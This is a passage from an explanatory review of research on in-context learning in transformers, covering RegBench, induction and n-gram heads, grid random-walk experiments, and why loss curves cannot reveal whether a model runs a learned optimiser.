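Akyürek and colleagues train on the usual next-symbol loss but don't score models by it. Even a perfect predictor has a loss of ln 4, or 1.386 nats, in a state with four moves and a loss of zero in a state with one, so the average partly reflects which machines the test contains. They report how often the model's top choice is a legal symbol, and they also compare its probabilities p with the true ones q:

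total variation distance = ½ · Σ_x |p(x) − q(x)|

The distance is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with nothing in common. If a state allows two symbols, each with probability 0.5, and the model gives them 0.4 each and spreads the remaining 0.2 over illegal symbols, the distance is 0.2.

Transformers did much better than the nine other architectures, most of which did worse than simple counting unless they had a lot of training data. Every architecture failed with a single layer. Kapl and colleagues later measured how error changed across the sequence for transformers that reuse their layers. The grown and looped models had lower error than an ordinary 12-layer transformer after about 15 symbols of the first string, and their advantage was largest around the fourth string.

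This is much better evidence of learning from context than a fall in average loss on web text. But Akyürek and colleagues also found that the transformers' method was close to copying. In an eight-layer model, one head looks for earlier places where the last two symbols occurred in the same order and attends to the symbol that came next. They call such heads n-gram heads and regard them as a higher-order version of induction heads. The head did not seem to prefer places where the machine had been in the same state, which one would expect it to do if the model had worked out the machine.

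The predictions fit this picture. For a 12-layer transformer, over the first 100 symbols of each test sequence, the average distance was

| Compared with | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| A small network given counts of what followed the last one and two symbols | 0.16 |
| A 3-gram model, which counts what followed the last two symbols | 0.21 |
| An algorithm that tries to reconstruct the machine | 0.31 |
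| The true language | 0.36 |

The transformer's predictions were therefore closer to those of a good counting method than to the true probabilities. But it had trained on only 2,500 sequences, and with more training, transformers predicted the languages better than plain counting does. A probe (a small network trained to read information out of a model's internal vectors) could also tell whether two positions came from the same machine state, and did so better for transformers than for other architectures. This shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the transformer uses it.

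Counting can do more than exact repetition, because a counter can produce and evaluate whole strings it has never seen, as long as it has seen their pieces. But a counter keeps the evidence from two different histories separate even when both lead to the same state, whereas someone who knew the machine could pool it.

### New languages from a familiar family

The training and test languages in RegBench are different, but the same procedure generates both. Akyürek and colleagues say that they evaluate learning under a fixed prior over languages, and they write down the ideal predictor:

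p(next symbol | text) ∝ Σ_L p(next symbol | L) · p(text | L) · p(L)

The sum runs over every language L that the procedure can generate and has the same form as the calculation for the two coins. The ideal predictor has all the languages built in and infers which one the text is in.

The difference is the number of languages. With 8 states, 10 symbols and two moves per state, each state can have its moves in 45 × 42 = 1,890 ways, so there are 1,890^8, or about 10^26, machines. This counts the same machine up to 40,320 times, because its states can be numbered in different orders. Correcting for that leaves about 10^21 machines, some of which still generate the same language. The largest training set had 40,000 sequences, so a model can't have stored the languages and must have learned something about how they are built.

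A model that succeeds on RegBench is therefore inferring a language within a family it learned in training. It seems clear that the model learned the particular language, since only the text could supply it. But the test doesn't show that the model could learn a different kind of language, such as one with nested brackets, and Akyürek and colleagues list learning outside the training distribution as an open question. Riechers and colleagues suggest that such learning may depend on the architecture, unlike the fall in loss on familiar data.

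### Familiar words in new roles

A pretrained language model allows a different test, because nobody trained it on the family of tasks in question. In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid and took a random walk from neighbour to neighbour. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the list of words visited. To continue the list correctly, the model has to name a neighbour of the last word, and which words are neighbours has nothing to do with their usual meanings.

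They measured rule-following accuracy, the total probability that the model gives to legal neighbours. It rose slowly at first, then much faster after a certain amount of context, which was greater for larger grids. Shortly before this faster rise, the model's internal vectors for the words came to form the grid when plotted in two dimensions.

When a sequence steps between neighbouring words on a grid of 16, a predictor that knows only which words are in play has a loss of ln 16, or 2.77 nats. One that knows every word's neighbours has an average loss of 1.13 nats, since each word has two, three or four of them. Learning the neighbours would therefore lower the loss, but a model could achieve the same drop just by remembering which words had followed each word.

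Park and colleagues considered this and tried to rule it out. If a model names a correct neighbour as soon as the current word has appeared once, its accuracy after l words on a grid of n should be about

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

For 25 words, the formula gives 64% after 25 words of context and 98% after 100. The measured curve did not match this shape, or that of a version that requires two earlier appearances. Park and colleagues conclude that the model was probably doing something more interesting than memorising. However, the formula assumes a perfect memory that switches on at once, so a mechanism that copies with gradually rising confidence would not follow it either.

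*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* argues for the simpler account. Neighbouring words in a random walk are always neighbours on the grid, so an induction head that repeats an earlier step always makes a legal move. The reply also reports that disabling the heads in these circuits made the model substantially worse at the task. This is a good reason to doubt that accuracy on the walk shows knowledge of the grid.

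Park and colleagues also arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, which conflicts with the order the model knows well. With enough context, the model followed the new order. Internally, the usual weekly cycle still dominated, and the scrambled ring appeared in weaker directions. So the text can override what the model learned in training about which word comes next without erasing it. New links between familiar words explain this result as well as a new map does.

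A better test requires the model to do something that the walk never showed. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, reproduced the rearranged vectors in four open models with 4 to 27 billion weights, then added a second task. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule such as "go two steps down the grid", and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. No step in the walk connects a word to the one two places below it, so the model can't get the answer by copying.

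The models' best accuracy was only about 40% on a grid of 16 words. For rules that move one step, naming any neighbour seen in the walk would score about 30% on a grid and 50% on a line. Accuracy was much higher when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, exceeding 75% for some models on the small grid. The models could therefore work out the rule from examples, but they had trouble using a map they had only inferred.

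The models reliably predicted the next word of the walk when they had to continue it immediately. But even a few formatting tokens between the walk and the answer sharply reduced accuracy, although the vectors reflected the grid at least as well as before. Lepori and colleagues call such representations inert, meaning that they exist but don't affect the response. The frontier reasoning models of early 2026, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, had some success on the rule task but were not reliable.

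In these results, the models succeed at directly continuing the text, which is all that the token-loss difference measures. It doesn't test whether a model can apply what it picked up to a different question. Loss on the walk could fall to its minimum, and the model might still be unable to identify what lies two steps from "apple".

### Tasks that training made unlikely

How well a model handles an unfamiliar task depends on its training data. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2026) treat training data as a mixture of tasks and divide the error on a new task into two parts. The first comes from task selection, which is finding the right task from the context, and the second from generalisation to tasks and sequences the model did not train on.

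The main result is a trade-off. If the training tasks follow a heavy-tailed distribution, with a fair number of extreme tasks, the model selects better when the test tasks differ from the usual ones. But it generalises worse when training data are limited, because a small sample represents the extremes poorly.

An ideal predictor needs more evidence to identify a task that was less probable in training. Let each task be a number, with most training tasks near 0, and suppose the text comes from task 10. If training tasks follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, task 10 is e^50 times less likely than task 0 before any text has been read, so the text must provide 50 nats of evidence to make the two equally likely. Under a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the ratio is about 1,200, and about 7 nats are enough. If training gave task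 10 zero probability, no amount of text would be enough. The two-coin predictor was in this position when it was given a fair coin, and its loss rose across the context.

Azizian and Hasan tested the theory on numerical sequences, such as a fluctuating quantity that keeps drifting back to its mean, so it is uncertain how closely language models follow the theory. They also cite three 2025 studies of numerical tasks, which all found that models extrapolate only to a limited extent to tasks outside their training distribution.

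A falling loss curve on ordinary text is weak evidence that a model learned a new mapping. Common sources contribute most of the tokens, so the average loss can fall by 0.4 nats while the model handles rare sources badly.

### Whether the model runs a learning algorithm of its own

Some researchers worry that a trained model could contain a mesa-optimiser, a process that searches for good solutions by its own criterion while the weights stay fixed. In-context learning would be an obvious place to find one, because the model's behaviour changes as it reads. Olsson and colleagues raise this possibility and report that they "did not observe any evidence of mesa-optimizers". They think induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, at least in small models.

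This conclusion is only as strong as the evidence about induction heads, which is much weaker for large models. If an optimiser produced some of the in-context learning in those models, Olsson and colleagues would probably have missed it.

The loss curve can't make up for this, because very different procedures can produce exactly the same curve. Take a coin whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, all values being equally likely. Here are three ways to predict the next flip after n flips, k of them heads:

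- Keep a probability for every possible bias, update them all after each flip, and average.
- Count the heads and answer (k + 1)/(n + 2).
- Start with the estimate 0.5 and, after each flip, move it part of the way towards the result (1 for heads, 0 for tails). The step is 1/3 of the gap after the first flip, 1/4 after the second, and so on.

All three procedures give 2/3 after one head and 3/4 after two heads. They agree after every possible sequence, so their losses are identical at every position. The last procedure is gradient descent on the squared error, the kind of optimisation used to train networks, while the second is plain counting. Someone who saw only the loss could not tell whether the predictor was optimising anything.

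Evidence from inside the model is more useful, but it can also be misread. Park and colleagues suggest that their model carries out an implicit optimisation, because a quantity called Dirichlet energy falls as the context grows. This energy is the sum of squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words, so it falls when neighbours move closer together. The fall doesn't show that the model is minimising the energy, because copying information between words that occur side by side might have the same effect.

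RegBench is an example of how whether a model has learned optimisation depends partly on the definition. Counting what followed each pair of symbols gives the maximum-likelihood estimate for a 3-gram model, so a transformer that counts solves an optimisation problem without any search. Akyürek and colleagues describe such cases as language models simulating smaller models with known estimation methods. Even if we call this learned optimisation, it is far from a system that pursues a goal of its own.

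Olsson and colleagues think in-context learning could be a safety concern even if it only locates behaviour that a model acquired in training, because a long context could still bring out behaviour that nobody expected or wanted.
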